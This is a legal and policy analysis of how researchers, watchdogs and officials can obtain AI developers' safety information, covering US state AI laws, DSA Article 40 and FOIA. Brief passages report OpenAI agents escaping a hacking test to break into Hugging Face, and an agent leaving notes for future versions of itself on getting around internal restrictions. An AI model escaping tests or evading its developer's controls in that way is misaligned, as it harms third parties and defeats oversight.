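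None of the three states adopted either remedy. The final laws give trade secrets the same protection as details that could endanger the public, and none sets out a way to contest a redaction.

The laws give officials less access than the bills that Hattingh read. All of those bills except California's let the attorney general request an unredacted copy of a developer's framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes such a clause, which also covered the state's homeland security division, in the version that New York first enacted. The final version repealed that text and has no equivalent. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the auditor's report only after the developer has redacted it. The state's public-records exemptions mention unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials, so legislators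 seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, but the Act gives them no right to it.

New York could still fill part of the gap without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and says the office may consider extra requirements, including that developers send it their safety frameworks. The office could plausibly ask for unredacted copies and a reason for each redaction, but it probably could not forbid redactions that the Act allows. California and Illinois have no comparable rule-making power over redactions, and both bar cities and counties from passing their own rules on the subject.

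Both remedies also apply only to text that a developer has written and then blacked out. If redactions became easier to challenge and nothing else changed, developers would have more reason to write vague documents, like some of those they posted under AB 2013. Hattingh acknowledges that under his proposals developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include in a framework, so his suggestion that the law list some compulsory details is needed too. New York's law goes slightly further than the others because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

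### What auditors could add

Of the three states, only Illinois gives an outsider the right to read redacted text. SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions, and must receive everything reasonably necessary to do so, including unredacted versions of published documents. Since that section allows only necessary redactions, a thorough auditor would have to check whether each one was necessary.

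The Act's rules are meant to keep auditors independent and discreet. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have, or be able to call on, technical experts in frontier-model safety. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, take no copies and limit its notes. This form of structured access answers the objection that no outsider can safely look at the material.

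The draft bills included similar audits, but Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer, with many other things to check, would have the interest or expertise to decide whether a disputed passage was a trade secret. The final wording gives some support to this doubt, because auditors must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, and a few questionable redactions might not count as material.

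The public will also see only part of what the auditor writes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". If the auditor concluded that a developer had no good reason to remove a failed test from its risk summary, the developer could black out the auditor's description of the test by claiming that it reveals a trade secret. Hiding the conclusion itself would be much harder to justify, because it reveals no technique. If the conclusion were published, a campaign group could give the attorney general expert evidence of a violation rather than just a suspicion.

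This would make challenges more likely and more likely to succeed, which is important when penalties are low. Developers usually publish one set of documents for the whole country, so a finding in Illinois could also prompt questions in California or New York. But the wait may be long, because the Act sets a date for developers to start hiring auditors but no deadline for the auditors to finish.

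A 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and instead requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the reviewers. Under a 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection against injury lawsuits. That would give developers a stronger commercial reason to show a reviewer their unredacted evidence than a $1 million penalty does, but certifiers might compete for customers by asking for less. A 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors, rules on their conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct.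 A requester who believed that an auditor had ignored obvious over-redaction could report the auditor, but she would still have no right to see the redacted passage.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog relying only on published documents accused OpenAI of breaching its safety framework. SB 53 makes such a breach punishable in the same way as a defective document. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides' arguments.

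OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. For models in this category, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken its framework, which it must follow by law.

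OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

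The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him.

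The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could not comment on investigations, or even say whether one existed. No public finding appears to have followed.

The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report, so anyone could compare them. Readers could use them to interpret the framework's disputed wording, but not to settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. That depends on the proxy tests and the experts' reasoning, and much of that evidence is probably in OpenAI's files. The Midas Project had no right to ask for it, and the attorney general had no duty to obtain it or reply to the group.

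OpenAI's point about ambiguity might carry less weight in court than it did in public. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no similar exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI wrote it. The law also lets a developer change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a developer in OpenAI's position could in future relax the rule before explaining the change.

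### When attorneys general ask for themselves

Attorneys general have powers that the AI laws don't mention. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

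The letter told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material. They included everything about the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, its rules for running tests safely, and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. One category covered notes that an AI agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for getting around OpenAI's internal restrictions. Much of this is safety information that outsiders cannot get. The letter warned that if OpenAI failed to preserve the material and the states later sued, it could face sanctions for destroying evidence. It also demanded that OpenAI stop certain tests of advanced hacking and protect any employees who reported wrongdoing.

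Bird's office announced the letter under the title *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), but the letter did not ask OpenAI to hand over or publish any documents. The 15 attorneys general based their account of the incident on press reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own statement, all of which were public. A demand to preserve evidence mainly serves to protect the material until someone makes a stronger demand.

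On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony, so the recipient can't simply ignore it as it could a researcher's letter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. Around the start of October, he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection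 agency, was investigating several AI developers at the same time.

Bonta has since sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

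The grounds CBS News names are general laws that long predate frontier AI. SB 53 appears to have been little help with the original incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the hack fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI itself disclosed it. This may be because most categories of critical safety incident in the law require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI's report to the Office of Emergency Services would have been confidential. OpenAI now supports a tougher version of the law.

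For a requester, an investigation like this has advantages over the AI statutes. The attorney general can demand internal records without knowing exactly what they contain, doesn't need to show a financial loss, and pays the lawyers out of public funds. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Bonta has also been building an AI accountability programme in his office. The programme should help his staff understand the technical material they receive.

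But the requester doesn't control any of this. Bonta chose the subject, and he can settle the case on terms that leave the documents sealed. OpenAI's answers to his subpoena don't automatically become public, though some may become public as evidence if the lawsuit continues. The Hugging Face hack also drew officials' attention because its victim noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A redaction that conceals a failed safety test has no such victim, so an attorney general may never learn of it unless an auditor or an employee reports it.

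## Can researchers in Europe compel a developer to share data?

In the European Union, some researchers have a right to request data that American state AI laws do not provide. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to share data with researchers who study the risks those services create. ChatGPT joined the list of such services at the end of August 2026. Eligible researchers will soon be able to request unpublished information from OpenAI, and a regulator can require the company to provide it. But the right covers only certain risks, and the social network X has rejected most researchers who asked for even public data.

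### ChatGPT's designation

The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in this group. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function.

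The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including searching the web. The announcement gives OpenAI four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026.

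Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin, so Ireland's coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on researchers' applications for non-public data. It can require OpenAI to share data, but it depends on the Commission to punish a refusal, because only the Commission can enforce the special duties of very large services, as Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* explains. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

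A researcher can use Article 40 only for services the Commission has designated, regardless of who developed the AI model behind them. She can request data from Google about the AI-written summaries in its search results because the Commission has designated Google Search, but she can't request data from Anthropic about Claude unless the Commission designates Claude too.

### What safety information a request could reach

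Article 40 has one route for non-public data, which includes most safety information, and another for data that anyone can see on the service. To get non-public data, a researcher must be studying "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures a company takes against them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being.

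Researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Its examples of data include the results of testing new features before launch, data on content-moderation systems, and logs of changes to those systems. The examples don't include tests for dangerous capabilities.

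The table applies these rules to safety information about OpenAI's models. The answers are predictions, because much depends on how the regulators interpret ChatGPT's designation.

| What the researcher wants | Could she get it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of testing a new search feature before launch | Probably | The rules give this kind of data as an example |
| Details of content filters and when OpenAI changed them | Probably | The rules mention moderation systems and change logs |
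| Records of conversations that harmed users' mental health | Possibly | Well-being is a listed risk, but she must protect personal data, and the conversations may not have involved a search |
| Tests of whether the model behind ChatGPT helps with biological weapons | Uncertain | Public security is a listed risk, but she must connect the tests to the designated service |
| Tests of a model OpenAI uses only internally | Unlikely | European users have no access to the model through ChatGPT |

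The uncertain cases depend partly on whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission does not appear to have separated the two. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess that function's risks too. They point out that even if this argument fails, the design and training of the underlying model affect the quality of the information that ChatGPT's search presents.

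That last argument would help a researcher who wanted to know how often ChatGPT misinformed voters, but it would be less help to one testing whether the model can plan a cyberattack, because that danger has little to do with searching the web. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how authorities apply it, since ChatGPT works differently from a conventional search engine. The EU's AI Act has separate duties and fines for developers of general-purpose models, but Mondaq warns that DSA duties such as researcher access don't fit neatly with the AI Act.

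Regulators can ask for more than researchers can. Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, allows the Commission and the Irish regulator to make OpenAI explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. They may use the data they obtain only to check whether OpenAI complies with the DSA, so researchers can't rely on them to pass it on.

### How to request non-public data

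Suppose a university researcher suspects that ChatGPT's search answers misled voters. She wants the results of OpenAI's pre-launch tests and a log of the changes it made after launch.

A researcher first applies to become a "vetted researcher" for a specific project. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, explain why she needs it, and promise to publish her results free of charge. A campaign group can qualify as a research organisation if it conducts scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Journalists and injured people can't use this route unless they join such an organisation. A business customer that wants to check a product before buying it can't use it either.

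OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds to help the researcher work out what to ask for. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and she can request data that it leaves out. This partly solves the problem that outsiders can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

She can apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in her own country, which makes a first assessment, or directly to Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator decides in both cases. It has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to send OpenAI a "reasoned request" or tell her why it won't. It can take longer if it gives her a reason and a new date. If it rejects her application, she can submit another.

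The reasoned request specifies what OpenAI must provide, by when and under what conditions. The regulator can let the researcher download the files or require her to use them in a secure environment from which she can't remove them. The second option is a form of structured access, and it makes it harder for OpenAI to justify refusing all access on security grounds.

OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue only that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to see the same data, or different data that would serve the researcher's purpose. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the rules give companies no express right to refuse a reasoned request or appeal against it.

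The regulator has another 15 days to decide. If OpenAI claims not to have the data, the regulator considers whether the company has supported that claim and whether the lack of data is permanent. If OpenAI objects on grounds of security or secrecy, the regulator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access would already prevent it. The regulator can consult experts who have no ties to either side.

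The American state laws let a developer black out a passage that contains a genuine trade secret. The European Commission's regulation, by contrast, explains that commercial considerations shouldn't lead to an automatic refusal, but can justify changing how the researcher gets access. If her request would reveal a secret testing method, for example, the regulator could let her read the material without copying it. It could also accept OpenAI's offer of different data, so a secrecy claim might still keep her from getting the part she most wanted.

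If OpenAI disagrees with the decision, it can ask for mediation. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and OpenAI must pay all the costs. Mediation can't force the regulator to change its decision, which stands if the two sides fail to agree. Either side can still go to court.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reasoned request or explain why not | Irish regulator | 80 working days, longer if justified |
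| Seek an amendment and propose an alternative | OpenAI | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | OpenAI | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | OpenAI and the regulator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | OpenAI and the regulator | 40 working days |

If everyone uses all the time they are allowed, these steps take almost eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. OpenAI may have replaced the model by then, though the researcher in the example could still learn how the old one affected an election.

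### Where a vetted researcher has little control

Once the regulator has sent the reasoned request, the researcher is mostly an observer. The regulator must tell her if OpenAI seeks an amendment or mediation, and it can ask her for information or invite her to join the mediation. But she has no right to join, and the regulator and OpenAI could agree to narrow her request without her.

She also can't share the data with anyone outside her application, including the reviewers of her article, or use it for another project. A second team that doubted her findings would have to apply separately and wait for a decision. These limits protect confidential material, but they make it hard for other researchers to check her work, as it already is for most developers' published safety tests.

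Researchers have been able to use this route only since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator received eight applications by the end of that year and that applicants withdrew six of them, but it doesn't explain why. Eight applications in two months are too few to judge the procedure by, especially since Ireland's regulator handles most of the large companies.

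The closest precedent for a request to OpenAI comes from AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is using the route for non-public data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, divert readers from news sites and so weaken media pluralism. This investigation concerns an AI product's effects on the public, so it fits the DSA's list of risks better than a test for dangerous capabilities would.

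Nobody can use Article 40 to compel OpenAI to share data until its new duties begin, but a researcher may still gain by preparing early. If Coimisiún na Meán accepted an application in October 2026 and took the full 80 working days, the reasoned request would reach OpenAI in late January or early February 2027, just after the duties begin.

### Public data, where the company decides first

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, without vetting by a regulator. The company must give them access "without undue delay" if they qualify. They don't need to be affiliated with a research organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU.

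On a social network, public data includes posts, likes and profiles. ChatGPT has no obvious equivalent, because it writes most answers for one user at a time. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the right as covering whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A researcher could argue that this includes any answer a member of the public would get by typing the same question. If regulators accepted that, she could collect answers in bulk and run her own tests, for example of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but she still couldn't see OpenAI's tests.

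The main weakness of this route is that the company itself judges requests for data that might embarrass it. A coordinator can't make the request on the researcher's behalf. If the company refuses, the researcher can complain to the authorities or go to court, and researchers have tried both against X.

### How X handled requests

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million. It attributed €40 million to X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The rest was for two other breaches, which MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* describes as the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark and a lack of transparency in its advertising records.

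The Commission's full reasoning became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision as evidence of European censorship. The committee said it had obtained the decision by subpoena. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined the parts of the decision that concern researchers.

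For five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and didn't approve any. In May 2024 its approval rate was 4.7%. The published copy conceals most other figures, so it isn't clear whether the rate later improved. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on these applications.

Applicants who persisted met further obstacles. X often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It repeatedly took more than a month to reply, sometimes only after the applicant followed up, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its own questions. Its rejections lacked the detail applicants needed to contest them. X could therefore refuse most requests without having to defend its refusals in detail.

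X also interpreted the law narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who wants to study campaigns to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would first have rejected her because she was outside the EU. It would then have argued that she was studying how bad actors used X rather than the characteristics of X's own systems, and that her research wasn't "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU.

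The Commission rejected this reasoning. The research has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, but the researcher doesn't have to live there, and her work can cover other countries too. X also can't refuse her just because she isn't affiliated with an institution. AI developers could make similar arguments. OpenAI might claim that a study of people using ChatGPT to produce propaganda concerns the users' behaviour and not its own system, but the Commission's response to X would count against that claim.

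The Commission also objected to X's prices and its ban on scraping (collecting data automatically from web pages). X offered researchers access equivalent to a service it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month. It steered rejected applicants towards its paid services, while its terms forbade them to collect the same public data themselves. A company that sells data to any paying customer can hardly argue that the data is too sensitive for researchers. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that refused researchers something it provided to its business customers.

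### What X promised to change

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping. It has six months to make the changes, and an independent auditor will then assess them. A researcher whom X wrongly rejected in 2023 may therefore wait more than three years for a proper answer.

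The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national coordinators, had reviewed the plan in June. It found the changes partly adequate but judged the whole plan insufficient because the audit measures were. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points that X must consider when carrying it out.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, complains that the public knows too little about what X agreed to. X hasn't explained how its new screening will work or how quickly it will decide on applications. Samuel also points to a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applications to X had led directly to access. Researchers choose whether to contribute, so the tracker may overrepresent failures, but its results are consistent with the low approval rate the Commission found.

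X may also have made these promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. Its legal challenge is still before the EU's courts, and Samuel warns that a successful appeal could change the obligations that researchers rely on. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to intervene in the case.

A company can approve every application and still withhold a lot of data. X committed to providing "appropriate volumes" of data, but Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that nobody has defined the phrase. They had already tested Meta's and TikTok's research tools. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they used automated accounts to record every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed showed them. They then requested the same posts through the official tools.

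Much of the material was missing. Meta's tool left out accounts with too few followers, which alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the company sends to a user's browser with each post. Many of the missing pieces would have shown how the platforms labelled or demoted content, so researchers could learn more about users' behaviour than about the companies'.

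The percentages apply to social networks, but an AI developer could do something similar. Suppose OpenAI gave researchers a tool that returned ChatGPT's answers without showing whether a safety filter had intervened. The researchers could count harmful answers, but they couldn't tell which safeguard had failed. They would need to collect answers from the ordinary product to find out whether the official tool was complete, which is why permission to scrape is valuable. X has promised only that its terms won't prohibit scraping, so it could still block scraping by technical means.

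Bekavac and Palmieri also worry that the auditor will only confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver. They want the auditor to compare what researchers receive with what users see. The Commission could ask for the same comparison if OpenAI ever builds a research tool for ChatGPT.

### Democracy Reporting International v X

While the Commission was investigating X, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), one of the organisations that X had rejected, went to court. DRI, a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, wanted public data, such as the reach of posts and the number of likes, to look for attempts to influence the German federal election of February 2025.

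DRI asked a Berlin court for an urgent order that month, according to its lawyers' filing, KM8's *Application for the issuance of a temporary injunction* (2025). The court at first ordered X to hand over the data, according to *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* by GFF (the Society for Civil Rights), a German group that supported the lawsuit. After a hearing in May, the court ruled against DRI because it found that DRI had waited too long to sue. German courts expect anyone who claims urgency to act within about one to two months. The court did accept that it had jurisdiction, which X had disputed, and GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presented that as a success for researchers.

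DRI tried again with the Hungarian election of April 2026. This time it gave X strict deadlines, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who worked for DRI and GFF. DRI applied for data in November 2025, X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. A different judge at the same Berlin court dismissed the case, deciding that German courts had no jurisdiction over it. DRI appealed.

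On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give DRI access to its public data until 30 June, without limits on quantity. A court spokesperson said the order took effect immediately, according to Kiprinform's *German appeals court orders X to share Hungary election data* (2026). X also had to pay the legal costs of both rounds, as the losing party normally does in Germany.

The court first had to decide whether DRI could sue in Berlin. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based, which for X's European subsidiary is Ireland. An exception lets them sue over a wrongful act where it causes harm. The court treated the refusal as equivalent to such an act. It reasoned that DRI planned to do its research in Berlin, so losing that research would cause harm there, even though the election was in Hungary.

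This part of the ruling matters a great deal to researchers with small budgets. Most of the largest online services, as well as OpenAI, have their European headquarters in Ireland, where lawsuits are comparatively expensive and losing one can be a serious financial risk. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues argue that few researchers could realistically enforce their rights if they had to sue in Dublin.

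The court then held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce directly. X argued that only individuals could count as researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments, finding that civil-society organisations can be researchers and that political aims don't disqualify them. It also found that DRI had explained why it needed the data and how it would protect personal information.

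Finally, the court accepted that the case was urgent, because an ordinary lawsuit would have ended long after the election. X had argued that DRI should have applied earlier, since the election date was known. The court replied that the law requires companies to provide access without undue delay, so researchers don't have to allow time for a lawsuit when they apply. Applying a few weeks before the research starts should be enough.

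DRI got its order two months after filing the case, while the Commission fined X almost two years after opening formal proceedings against it. A fine also doesn't give researchers the data they asked for. But DRI had wanted access from 1 January, and because of the refusal it still lost almost seven weeks of access during an election campaign.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. German law doesn't allow a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court in urgent proceedings, but X could still contest DRI's claim in an ordinary lawsuit. Other German courts often follow such rulings but don't have to, and courts elsewhere in the EU may disagree about where researchers can sue. The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle that question for all EU courts.

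The case also concerned only public data. A researcher who wanted OpenAI's internal test results couldn't use the case to bypass the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has no duty to give her non-public data until the regulator sends a reasoned request. Article 40(4) then requires the company to give access to the vetted researcher herself. If OpenAI ignored the request, she could argue that she has the same kind of right as DRI and can enforce it in her own country. The Berlin court did not have to decide whether that argument is correct.

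## Can the public get the information from a government that holds it?

American researchers have no counterpart to Article 40, and public-records laws apply only to governments. But governments are collecting more safety information from developers, and the public can request it once officials have a copy. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), almost anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason.

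In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Participating developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public might be able to request those logs and any test reports that officials write or receive.

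FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study because the private researchers had kept the data, even though the government had a right to ask for it. If a developer shows officials its test results on its own computers and doesn't hand over a copy, the public may therefore be able to request only the officials' notes.

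### From request to judgment

A requester writes to the agency and describes the records clearly enough for its staff to find them. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, and it can generally take ten more in unusual circumstances. An organisation that mainly distributes information can ask for faster treatment if it urgently needs to inform the public about government activity. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to speed up the request.

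If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to a more senior official there. If the agency misses its deadline, she can sue without appealing first. The nonprofit Campaign Legal Center relied on this rule in its *Complaint* (2026), which sought unrelated records.

In a lawsuit, the agency normally has to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The requester uses the index to decide which refusals to contest. She can also argue that the agency didn't search properly, or that it should have released the harmless parts of a record.

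The judge then decides the matter afresh. The agency must justify its refusal, and the judge reads the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one such case. This is much better for a requester than the American state AI laws, which don't specify who must prove that a redaction was necessary. But judges tend to defer to officials about national security, even when they inspect the records privately.

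Lawsuits can also take years. U.S. Right to Know, a research group, sued the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2024. In August 2026 the judge told the agency to finish producing records by 7 September or risk sanctions (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026)). A requester in a hurry can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order made before the case is decided, but judges don't always grant one. FOIA Advisor (2026) reports that one judge denied an injunction to American Oversight, which wanted the training documents of officials who redacted the Epstein files.

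### The exemptions that matter most for AI

FOIA has nine exemptions, and an agency can claim several for the same page. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for reasons of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows the agency to withhold. The Justice Department keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3.

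Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice and deliberations before a decision. It would usually cover a draft assessment of a model but not a rule the agency has adopted, because the public is entitled to know the policies that officials apply.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information the government obtained from someone else. It is the obvious exemption to claim for developers' own test results, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made it much easier to use.

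The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. Courts had long treated business information supplied under compulsion as confidential only if its release would make such information harder for the government to collect or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. A trial judge found no substantial harm and ordered release, and a trade association for food retailers took the case to the Supreme Court. Six of the nine justices rejected the competitive harm requirement. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. They left open whether the promise is essential.

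Developers can easily meet this standard. Most keep their evaluation methods private, and officials can promise secrecy in the agreement under which they receive the material. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the federal framework was supposed to include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Under the old standard, an agency might have had to explain how a rival could profit from learning that a model had failed a biological-risk test. Now it can cite the developer's practice of keeping such information private and the government's promise of secrecy.

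Requesters still have some arguments. A conclusion that government testers reached themselves isn't information obtained from the developer, although a report of it may also reveal information that was. Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold information under most exemptions, and some judges have applied this requirement to commercial information. But proving that the public badly needs a test result doesn't defeat Exemption 4, because American law doesn't weigh that need against a valid claim of commercial confidentiality.

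### How a developer can stop a release

Even an agency that wants to publish may face a lawsuit from the company. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports on the company's employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA itself gave Chrysler no right to block release, because the exemptions allow but do not require agencies to withhold records. But a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, if release would break another law. Companies usually cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without authority.

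Agencies generally have to warn a company before they release material it has marked as confidential, so the company can object and then sue to block the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. Courts have treated the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4, so when *Argus Leader* gave agencies a broader reason to refuse requests, it also made it harder for them to release the same material voluntarily.

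A developer may benefit from suing to block disclosure even if its case is weak, because a few months of delay can last longer than the model stays on the market. Meanwhile, the requester has to argue about a document that the agency and the developer have read but she hasn't.

### Protect Democracy's request

The most important current FOIA case about frontier AI, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, filed on 1 September 2026, concerns how the government reviews models. Protect Democracy did not ask for developers' test results, and it expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds that determine which models the government reviews. If it won, the public would learn the government's rules, but not whether any model had passed a safety test.

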